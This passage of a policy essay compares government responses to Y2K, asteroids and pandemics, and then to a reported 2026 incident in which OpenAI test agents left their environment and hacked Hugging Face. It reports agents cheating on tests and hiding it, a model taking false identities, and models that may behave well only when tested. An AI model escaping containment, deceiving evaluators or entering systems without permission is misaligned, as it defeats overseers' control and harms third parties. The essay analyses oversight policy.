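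Countries that had seemed badly prepared also came through well, which surprised the committee and Koskinen. The committee suggested that these countries had learned from others and made many repairs in the last two months, and that their backup plans had worked. That may be right, but few officials wanted to find out how much of the spending had been unnecessary. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reported that a House subcommittee had concluded the federal money was not wasted, partly because companies had also spent heavily, and that it would probably not investigate further.

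### Asteroids

Asteroids have hit Earth many times, and one probably killed off the dinosaurs. In 1908 an object from space exploded over Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometers of forest. But no impact in recorded history is known to have destroyed a city, let alone a civilization.

In July 1994 pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left huge dark scars in its atmosphere. NASA (2019) later called this a wake-up call that large collisions still happen. The month after the impact, at the direction of Congress, NASA announced a committee to plan a catalog of every asteroid and comet more than about a kilometer across that crosses Earth's orbit. In July 1998 the agency set up an office to find at least 90% of these objects, then thought to number about 2,000, by the end of the next decade (NASA, 1998).

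A collision on another planet seems to have worked as a precedent for one on Earth. But the comet was probably not the only cause. Congress had asked NASA to study the danger in 1990, and astronomers had recommended a survey in 1992. In March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid might hit Earth in 2028, but soon withdrew the warning. *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet strike, opened that May, less than two weeks before a House hearing on asteroids on May 21 (NASA, *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements*, 2008).

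Scientists can estimate the danger without having seen such a disaster, because they can date craters and count the objects in nearby orbits. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* puts impacts around the size that would threaten civilization roughly a million years apart. A survey can then reduce the uncertainty by a known amount. Suppose the yearly chance is one in a million and astronomers find 90% of the objects, none of which is on course for Earth. The danger that remains in the near future comes from the missing 10%:

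1/1,000,000 × 0.1 = 1/10,000,000

The survey was also cheap, at about $4 million a year for much of the 2000s, and by 2011 NASA had met its goal. In 2005 Congress had given the agency a further goal, to find 90% of objects at least 140 meters across, any of which could destroy a large city, within 15 years. *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says* put the cost of the necessary telescopes at $800 million to $1 billion over 12 to 15 years, and reported that astronomers had found only about 15% of the objects. Congress had not provided the money, and NASA missed the 2020 deadline.

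In February 2013, an asteroid about 17 meters across exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and broken glass injured more than a thousand people. NASA's budget for finding asteroids reached $40 million in 2014, ten times its 2009 level. The increase looks like another response to a small precedent, though the budget had begun to rise before the explosion.

### What made action possible without an attacker?

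Governments might find it easier to act on a danger that nobody intends if it has a fixed date, a measurable probability, a cheap remedy or an agency in charge. The table shows which of these applied to the year 2000 fault and to asteroids. It also covers pandemics before 2020, which the United States often treated as a lower priority than experts wanted.

| Danger | Fixed date? | Could experts estimate the probability? | First remedy and cost | Who was in charge? | Result |
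|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 fault | Yes | Poorly | Repair software: about $100 billion in the US | A presidential council | Finished on time |
| Asteroids over 1 km | No | Yes | Survey: a few million dollars a year | NASA | Met the goal |
| Asteroids over 140 m | No | Yes | Better telescopes: up to $1 billion | NASA | Missed the deadline |
| Pandemics before 2020 | No | Roughly | Vaccines, stockpiles and hospital capacity: billions of dollars | Several agencies | Bursts of money, then cuts |

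No single item in the table explains all the results. The year 2000 repairs were very expensive and based on poor estimates, but they had a deadline. The survey of large asteroids had no natural deadline, but it cost almost nothing for a national budget. The search for smaller asteroids faltered when the price rose, even though it had a clear agency and a good estimate. A government may therefore need either a date it cannot avoid or a remedy so cheap that few people object.

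In both the year 2000 repairs and the large-asteroid survey, officials could count the work they had finished. They could publish the share of computer systems repaired or asteroids found, and so claim credit before anyone knew whether a disaster would have happened. This partly solves the problem that voters can't see the disasters that officials prevent.

Loss of control over AI has few of these advantages. It has no set date, experts disagree widely about its likelihood, and nobody has a proven fix. A government can count the models it has tested, but it can't say it has found 90% of the ways an AI system might escape control, because nobody knows how many there are.

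Demonstrations may be the most useful part of the comparison. A laboratory can run a controlled test of whether an AI model will resist shutdown, much as an engineer could set a computer's clock forward to see whether its software would fail. The engineer's result was more persuasive because everyone agreed that the date would arrive and that the software would behave as it had in the test. People can reasonably dispute whether an AI model would act in ordinary use as it did in an artificial test.

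### What four cases can't show

These cases are well known because the government acted. Historians rarely write about a danger that appeared in a popular novel but prompted no government action, so it is easy to overestimate how much stories influence governments.

Convincing accounts of a president who read a book or watched a film and then changed policy don't show that stories make governments more likely to act. Suppose that 100 unprecedented dangers come to a government's attention over several decades. Twenty of them feature in a successful novel or film, and the government acts on 5 of those. It also acts on 20 of the other 80. The government has acted on a quarter of each group, so stories made no difference, but a historian could still write five such accounts.

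Many stories have led to no government action. Clinton told the reporters, "I read so many things," and most of what he read presumably had no effect on the budget. *The Terminator*, a hit film about machines that try to exterminate humanity, came out a month after Reagan signed NSDD-145 and led to no comparable directive on AI. Governments may respond to fiction only when, as with *WarGames*, trusted officials can confirm that part of the story is true.

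All four cases are also American, and each had several possible causes. A novel, a terrorist attack, worrying intelligence and the president's own interest could all have contributed to Clinton's 1998 germ weapons policy, so we can't know whether he would have adopted it without the novel.

### Pandemics before 2020

Pandemics, by contrast, had plenty of precedents. Influenza pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and four in about a century suggests a yearly chance of around 4%. That is about 40,000 times the chance of a civilization-threatening asteroid impact, although most pandemics do far less damage than such an impact would. The 1918 pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people.

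The United States did act on the danger. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* notes that Clinton's push for better defenses in 1998 included planning for an influenza pandemic. In 2005 President George W. Bush read John Barry's history of the 1918 outbreak and asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for another. Bird flu was spreading in Asia at the time, so the book was again only part of the reason. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) credits both Bush and Barack Obama with making defenses against epidemics and other health threats a priority.

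The effort was uneven, however. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes only "a brief surge" of spending on state and local laboratories after 2001. According to Sell and Watson, by 2014 the proposed budget for preparing hospitals was 46% below its 2006 level, and funding for the main program for state and local health departments was 30% below its 2002 level. Total biodefense funding stayed roughly level from 2006 to 2013, so the cuts fell on parts of the system that a natural pandemic would strain as severely as an attack would. The government also handed out most of the protective masks in the national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them.

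A precedent was therefore not enough to keep a government prepared. Someone could still blame memory, since hardly any official in 2019 remembered the 1918 pandemic, and the 2009 pandemic was milder than many had feared. This is plausible, but it changes the claim about AI. If a pandemic that killed 50 million people can lose its influence because it happened a century ago, while a comet hitting Jupiter helps to start a search of the sky, then government action depends on whether officials have a recent, vivid example in mind, even if it is not large or close to the danger they fear.

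## What did governments do after AI agents escaped control in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and, without being told to, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some people had argued that governments neglected the risk of losing control of AI because it had no precedent, but until then there had been little chance to test that explanation. What governments did over the next five months is a rough test of it.

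OpenAI had instructed its agents to attack something because it was measuring how well they could hack. The company called the result an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The breach was therefore both a loss of control and a cyberattack. A case in which an agent resisted correction without breaking into anything would have been a better test of which danger officials care about.

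### What the explanations predict

The availability heuristic predicts that concern will surge after the event and fade as people forget it. The research on attackers predicts that officials will treat the breach as a cyberattack, assign it to security agencies and focus less on why the agents escaped. If officials mainly care about the next election, they will probably start with statements, which are easy to make, and leave difficult laws until later.

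Political scientists explain such moments without relying on bias. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that a new policy needs a problem that officials have noticed, a proposal that specialists have already worked out, and favorable politics. These three develop largely separately, and Kingdon called the short periods when they come together "policy windows". A crisis or an election can open a window, which closes if attention moves on or nobody has a workable proposal.

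Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined such crises, or focusing events, by comparing hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defined a focusing event as one that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time, and an event can qualify because it is a sign of greater harm to come. These events tended to change policy more when organized groups were ready to use them.

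The time between a focusing event and a resulting law varies widely. After years of deadlock, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 led to the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The Patriot Act took less than seven weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Five months without a law on AI is therefore not unusual enough to count as neglect.

### What Congress did

The first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came about a week after the breach became public. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including loss of control. Roll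 Call reported that companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

On the same day, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* on the FRONTIER Act, which proposed audits and transparency reports for leading developers. Its sponsors had taken it from a broader AI bill, so at least part of the response used existing ideas, as Kingdon would expect.

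On August 10, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into other companies' systems during tests. In letters with a total of 51 signatures, the lawmakers asked how the agents had escaped and how the companies had monitored them (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that people on Capitol Hill gave polite dismissals when asked in early September whether Congress might respond. The Senate was in recess until September 14, and House leaders had just cut two weeks from the calendar so that members could campaign for the midterm elections. Several members of Congress had asked for hearings on the breach, but Irwin found no committee preparing one. A budget bill and a war with Iran were also competing for Congress's attention.

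Senators began to respond within days. In the second week of September, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He demanded internal communications and technical details by October 1 and asked who would be liable "when AI goes rogue" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules.

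Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" on September 30. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Chris Painter, whose organization METR had investigated the breach, testified that about 700 agents took part and that the hacking was "just an offshoot" of a larger effort by the agents to cheat on their tests and hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

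Few of the fall's proposals in Congress advanced. Bills from Senators Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley had no date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a safety bill from senators of both parties as early as mid-September. A month later, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought a reported bill from the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was far from a deal.

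Many Democrats also rejected the original FRONTIER Act because it would have overridden state laws. People who agreed that AI was dangerous could still disagree about whether the federal government or states such as California should regulate it.

By December 4, Congress had three more ambitious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

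| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

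The SAFE AI Act would do much more than prevent another Hugging Face incident. Its regulator could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

The bill is a long way from becoming law. It was the only one of the three with support from both parties, though only one Republican backed it. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, two years after the breach.

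### What the White House did

On September 29, the day before Hawley's hearing, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that it asks of developers:

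- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members

Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. That clause closely matches the summer's incidents, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed by then.

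The accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of later laws. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the accord's terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The charter it adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology.

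Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force ordered the president's science advisers to study AI risks. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force also planned a system for companies to report problems such as breaches and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Its leaders warned companies that failing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting.

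In early December the six companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the December date applies only to hiring the auditor and that there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

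Trump's remarks on AI changed more than U.S. policy did. On September 14, two months after the breach, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. When the accord was signed on September 29, he called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. In early November, he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management but that the United States opposed "robust regulation".

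Trump's "hoax" remark is weak evidence against the view that officials only needed a precedent to act. He was talking about human extinction, and a break-in at one company is a poor precedent for that.

### What other governments did

The breach happened at an American company, so other governments had less power to respond. Some also already had relevant institutions or rules. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing advanced models. Irwin cites one of its reports, which described an Anthropic model taking on several false identities. The institute had started working on loss of control well before July, so the fact that it continued is weak evidence of the breach's effect.

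The European Union's code of practice had asked developers to assess loss of control since July 2025, and its AI Act, adopted in 2024, allowed fines for providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The EU and California therefore both had relevant rules before any frontier model was publicly known to have escaped and hacked another company. This is evidence against the strongest version of the psychological explanation, that governments can't act on a danger until they have seen an example of it.

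International meetings continued through the summer, including a United Nations summit on AI and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China. Both events take place every year, so they were not responses to the breach. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the UN's forum on AI was making progress.

In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework, within a year, for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported. Earlier that month, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China had not. The signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate," but they set no deadlines, according to The Next Web.

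China came up repeatedly in Washington as a reason for caution about regulation. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate without control. Neither senator's argument depends on how easily people remember the July breach.

### Did attention fade?

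Attention rose in July and August, fell in early September and then grew again. By December Congress had stronger proposals than it had in July. A prediction that interest would peak soon after the breach and then decline would have been wrong over these five months.

The dip in early September lasted only days. If fading memory had caused it, as the prediction suggests, it should have continued. The Senate recess may explain part of the dip but not why it ended, because Hawley and Van Hollen acted before the Senate returned on September 14.

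Later disclosures kept the subject in the news. On September 4, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks. Anthropic eventually reported four cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems without permission. The first case the Super Intelligence Force considered involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

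Regular reminders can hide the fading of each memory. Suppose that every incident adds 100 units of attention and that half of all attention disappears each month. After a single incident, attention falls to about 6 in four months:

100 × 0.5⁴ = 6.25

If another incident comes to light every month, attention rises instead:

100 → 150 → 175 → 187.5 → 193.75

People forget at the same rate in both cases. Measuring how quickly concern about AI fades would require several months without a new incident, and 2026 had no such period. Five months is also short compared with the roughly ten years it took American households to give up the extra flood insurance they had bought after a flood.

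The availability heuristic predicts, more narrowly, that officials will prepare for a repeat of the event they remember. The accord's clause on unintended hacking supports this prediction. So does the Kill Switch Act, although a shutdown order would be useful in other emergencies too. The SAFE AI Act is evidence against it, because its sponsors were addressing the danger of AI systems improving themselves faster than people could supervise them, which experts had described but nobody had seen.

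### Did officials treat the breach as an attack?

In many ways, governments treated the escapes as a security problem. The Senate hearing's title refers to "AI Agent Attacks". Under the Kill Switch Act, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which models and incidents the law covers. The head of the country's intelligence agencies chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Stanciuc says the escapes were treated in the August letters as close to a national security problem.

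The agents attacked another company, and cybersecurity agencies know how to investigate that. Treating the breach as a cyberattack would be a mistake only if it led officials to ignore why the agents escaped, and mostly it did not. The Kill Switch Act explicitly covers loss of control, the accord calls for companies to monitor alignment, and the science advisers are to study control of models separately from cybersecurity.

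The hearing covered much more than its title suggests. Of the five witnesses Liu describes, only Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos spoke mainly about ordinary cyberattacks. Painter described the agents' efforts to hide their cheating. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, warned that models were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, talked about companies putting AI systems in charge of building their own successors.

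Officials mostly blamed the developers rather than the models. Hawley said at the hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it." This is closer to how courts treat a company whose dam has burst than to how governments treat terrorists, whom they try to catch or deter.

Existing law may favor the attacker view more than officials do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that criminal laws usually require proof of what a person intended, which is difficult to establish when an autonomous system does the damage. Prosecutors can charge a hacker under laws written decades ago, but they may struggle to charge anyone when an agent hacks without instructions. Ohm wanted lawmakers to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if nobody intended them or was careless.

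A comparison with June gives more support to the idea that governments respond more forcefully to misuse. That month, the Commerce Department learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, allowing the model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality quickly enough. The department lifted the controls within weeks.

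The government used compulsory powers to address a possible route to misuse, but responded to the July escape with a voluntary accord. This would make sense if officials were more alarmed by human attackers than by AI agents escaping control.

The two cases differ in other ways, though. The Commerce Department already had the power to keep technology from foreigners, but no law guarantees that a developer can shut down a system that gets out of control, Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call. The administration was also on poor terms with Anthropic (Basu calls the company's chief executive a "MAGA bogeyman"), so it might have treated another company more gently in June.

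### Did statements come before costly law?

This prediction did best. The table separates the American federal response by how much it required of anyone.

| Kind of response | Examples | What it required of AI companies by December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Letters in August, Hawley's investigation and hearing in September | To answer questions, though Altman declined to testify |
| Proposals | Kill Switch Act in July, three broader bills by December | Nothing unless Congress passes them |
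| Executive action | Accord in September, task force in October, deadlines in December | To keep voluntary promises |
| Binding law | None on loss of control | Nothing new |

A politician can write a letter in an afternoon at little risk. Introducing a bill takes more work, but a bill costs companies and taxpayers nothing until it passes. The accord let Trump claim progress without imposing rules that companies might oppose. His adviser David Sacks said the same day that the companies were "accepting responsibility" because of the president's leadership.

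The December deadlines also suit officials who need to show progress. By New Year's Day, the White House can count how many of the six companies have hired an auditor. It will take much longer to learn whether the auditors found anything, or whether a company changed a model because of what they found.

Nearly any theory of politics predicts that letters will come before laws, because Congress has to hold hearings, draft text and build a majority even if its members think decades ahead. The lack of a law by December is therefore weak evidence of short-term thinking. Stronger evidence would be a sensible, affordable bill that members privately supported but did not pursue because voters would not reward them for it.

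The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act seems intended to give a new regulator time to hire staff and write standards. Politicians would gain little from using it to postpone the bill's burdens, because if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, most of its measures would take effect before the presidential election of November 2028.

### What else could have caused the response?

Several other things happened in the same months, and some probably mattered as much as the breach.

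On September 8, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that safeguards for superintelligence were inadequate and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hawley cited these warnings in the letter that opened the investigation. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

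The dates help to separate these causes. The Kill Switch Act and the August letters came before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't explain them. Hawley opened his investigation after both the breach and the resignation, and might not have done so after only one of them. The escapes may also have made the warnings more persuasive, since a researcher who says that companies are losing control of AI is easier to believe after agents have escaped.

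Criminals' use of AI was growing too. Gaudette told the Senate hearing about an attacker who used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system quickly tried thousands of passwords but failed because the utility had changed the default ones. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Officials would have had good reasons to improve cybersecurity even if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment. This makes it harder to attribute measures against hacking in general, such as the new reporting system, to the breach.

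The midterm elections kept members of Congress away from Washington in September, but they also gave candidates a reason to take a position on AI, since most voters told pollsters they wanted safeguards. Hashim and Irwin thought Democrats were publishing proposals in October partly to prepare for control of Congress and partly to stop Republicans from passing their own bill first. Sanders later said in an interview, quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country.

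The Democrats won, and the new Congress convenes in January 2027. A change of majority can by itself open what Kingdon calls a policy window. If Congress passes a law on loss of control in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the breach contributed, because the Democrats were already writing bills.

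## Can the pattern be explained without psychological bias?

Governments might do more about AI misuse than about loss of control even if no official had any of the biases that psychologists describe. They may have had better evidence about misuse, known better how to prevent it, or already had agencies for the job. Preventing misuse may also have cost powerful companies less. Loss of control could also be so unlikely that governments are right to give it low priority.

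### Evidence of misuse came first

In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies, according to Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Clear cases of AI systems acting on their own came later. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Britain's AI Security Institute on an incident that affected users of GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The institute said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

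Misuse is also easier to test. An evaluator can ask a model for help with a pathogen and have a biologist grade the answer. Testing whether a model would resist control is harder, because a model that detects the test may behave well only during it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, found that current systems showed early signs of some relevant abilities, but not enough to enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

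Officials who ask experts for help get conflicting answers. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI and found that 82% contradicted each other, against 37% for AI's effect on jobs. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about what AI can do now but not about how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests may hold stronger views than most experts, so the field as a whole could be less divided.

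If officials were responding to evidence, they would act on any strong finding, including a dull laboratory result, and would not lose interest as an incident fades from memory. The rise in attention after July 2026 fits this explanation, but it also fits the availability heuristic. The European and Californian rules are harder to explain by the availability heuristic, because they covered loss of control before the public knew of any serious escape.

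### Officials know how to guard against germs and hackers

Governments can lock up dangerous pathogens and make hospitals patch their networks, but nobody has a proven way to ensure that a highly capable AI system does what its developers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing the risk of loss of control as a research priority, so officials lack both a remedy and a settled way to measure the danger.

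Suppose that misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, loss of control has an 8% chance, and either catastrophe would cost 1,000. A program against either danger costs 10 and halves the chance if it works. Officials are 90% sure that the misuse program would work, but only 10% sure about the other. The expected savings are:

Misuse: 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 45

Loss of control: 0.08 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4

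An unbiased government would pay for the first program and refuse the second, although the dangers are almost equally likely. But it should fund research. If the control program were 90% likely to work, it would save 36, or 26 after its cost. A research project with a one in five chance of making it that reliable would be worth about 5, so the government should be willing to pay 2 for it. A lack of remedies can therefore explain why governments spend little on controlling AI systems, but not why they would spend little on learning how to control them. Britain's fund for alignment research is the kind of spending we would expect if this explanation were correct.

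### Existing agencies own the familiar threats

Health departments employ people to prepare for epidemics, and security agencies employ people to stop hackers. When AI makes either danger worse, these agencies can ask for more money to do what they already do. Few governments had any office responsible for loss of control over AI before Britain founded its AI institute in 2023. If the lack of a responsible office is the main cause of neglect, giving an agency the job should increase work on the problem even if nobody's opinion of the danger changes.

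Some people want governments to rely on the tools they already have. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI panic* (2026) treats AI's unexpected behavior and embedded bias as engineering and governance problems that testing, outside audits and clear standards can solve. It discusses building safeguards into the AI that federal agencies buy. Such rules would not apply to a model that its developer is still testing, such as the one OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

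This explanation may still depend on psychological bias at an earlier stage. American biodefense has large budgets partly because officials reacted to the anthrax letters. If vivid memories determined which agencies governments created, they can still influence spending after everyone who had them has retired.

### Slowing down is expensive

The British policy institute Chatham House (2026) argues that international AI governance has failed because of political economy, "not due to a lack of foresight". Catching hackers costs AI companies little and protects their customers, but slowing development would reduce the companies' revenue. American politicians also fear that a slowdown would let China catch up, as senators said at the September hearing.

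Two governments can both understand the danger and still race. Suppose each gets a benefit of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and end up with 1. Veiga reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in July 2026 that AI must not evade human control. Yet CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* says that concrete international agreements do not yet exist and that Washington appears to be years from a consensus of its own. Concern in Beijing and Washington is evidently not enough to produce an agreement.

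If interests explain the pattern, we would expect governments to avoid any measure that slows leading developers, whichever danger it addresses. The export controls of June 2026 are evidence against this, because they led Anthropic to withdraw two leading models over possible misuse. The companies' own behavior also fits this explanation poorly. In September, Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. President Trump played down the need for government checks that same weekend.

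Companies might benefit from a slowdown if it kept out smaller competitors. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises taking Anthropic's warning seriously, but not using it as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing. Anyone who explains policy by companies' interests must therefore say in advance which companies would gain from which rules. Otherwise they can cite self-interest both when a company fights regulation and when it asks for it.

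If incentives explain the neglect, officials should also speak more freely once their careers are over. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British Defence Secretary who was retiring from Parliament called for a ban on superintelligent AI. But one case is weak evidence, and the former minister may simply have become more worried as AI improved.

### The case that alarm is the mistake

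If the danger is small or remote, psychological bias isn't needed to explain why governments give it low priority. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is less worried about AI killing humanity than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. A government that shared this view would concentrate on misuse even if faulty memory did not distort its judgment.

In 2025, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, observed that policymakers had moved away from existential risks at that year's AI summit in Paris. It called this "all to the good" for the time being, since resources were limited and other AI risks were more urgent, but it added that policymakers must understand the threat as AI approaches general intelligence. In another Brookings piece, *Why AI safety requires more than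 industry self-regulation*, Wheeler argued in September 2026 for going beyond self-regulation so that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. The two positions are compatible, because a government could sensibly have given loss of control a low priority in early 2025 and raised it as models became more capable.

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. Lind notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, agree on this despite having little else in common. Khan says law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. Lind sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defense, and thinks governments should regulate it by sector. Lind criticizes both industry self-regulation and a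 comprehensive AI law for treating AI as a single thing.

This approach suits a faulty medical program, which health regulators understand better than a new AI agency would. It works poorly for general-purpose agents that escape before anyone has deployed them in a particular sector. Prosecution also works mainly after the harm, so it is no deterrent against a disaster that would destroy the courts too, as Wiener pointed out.

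CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* places AI in a series of predicted catastrophes that never came, including the population bomb and peak oil. It suggests that today's imaginary disasters are modeled on nuclear war, which did pose an existential risk. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust people who confidently predict catastrophe, but they are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction of it.

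The most systematic criticism comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI to identify the assumptions behind them. In September 2024 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and found 233 results. Removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject left 81, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

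Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans, and many tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Others made surprisingly precise forecasts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, for instance, suggested that language-based agents could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%, while Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. Thorstad was an exception, arguing that physical limits and declining research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence implausible.

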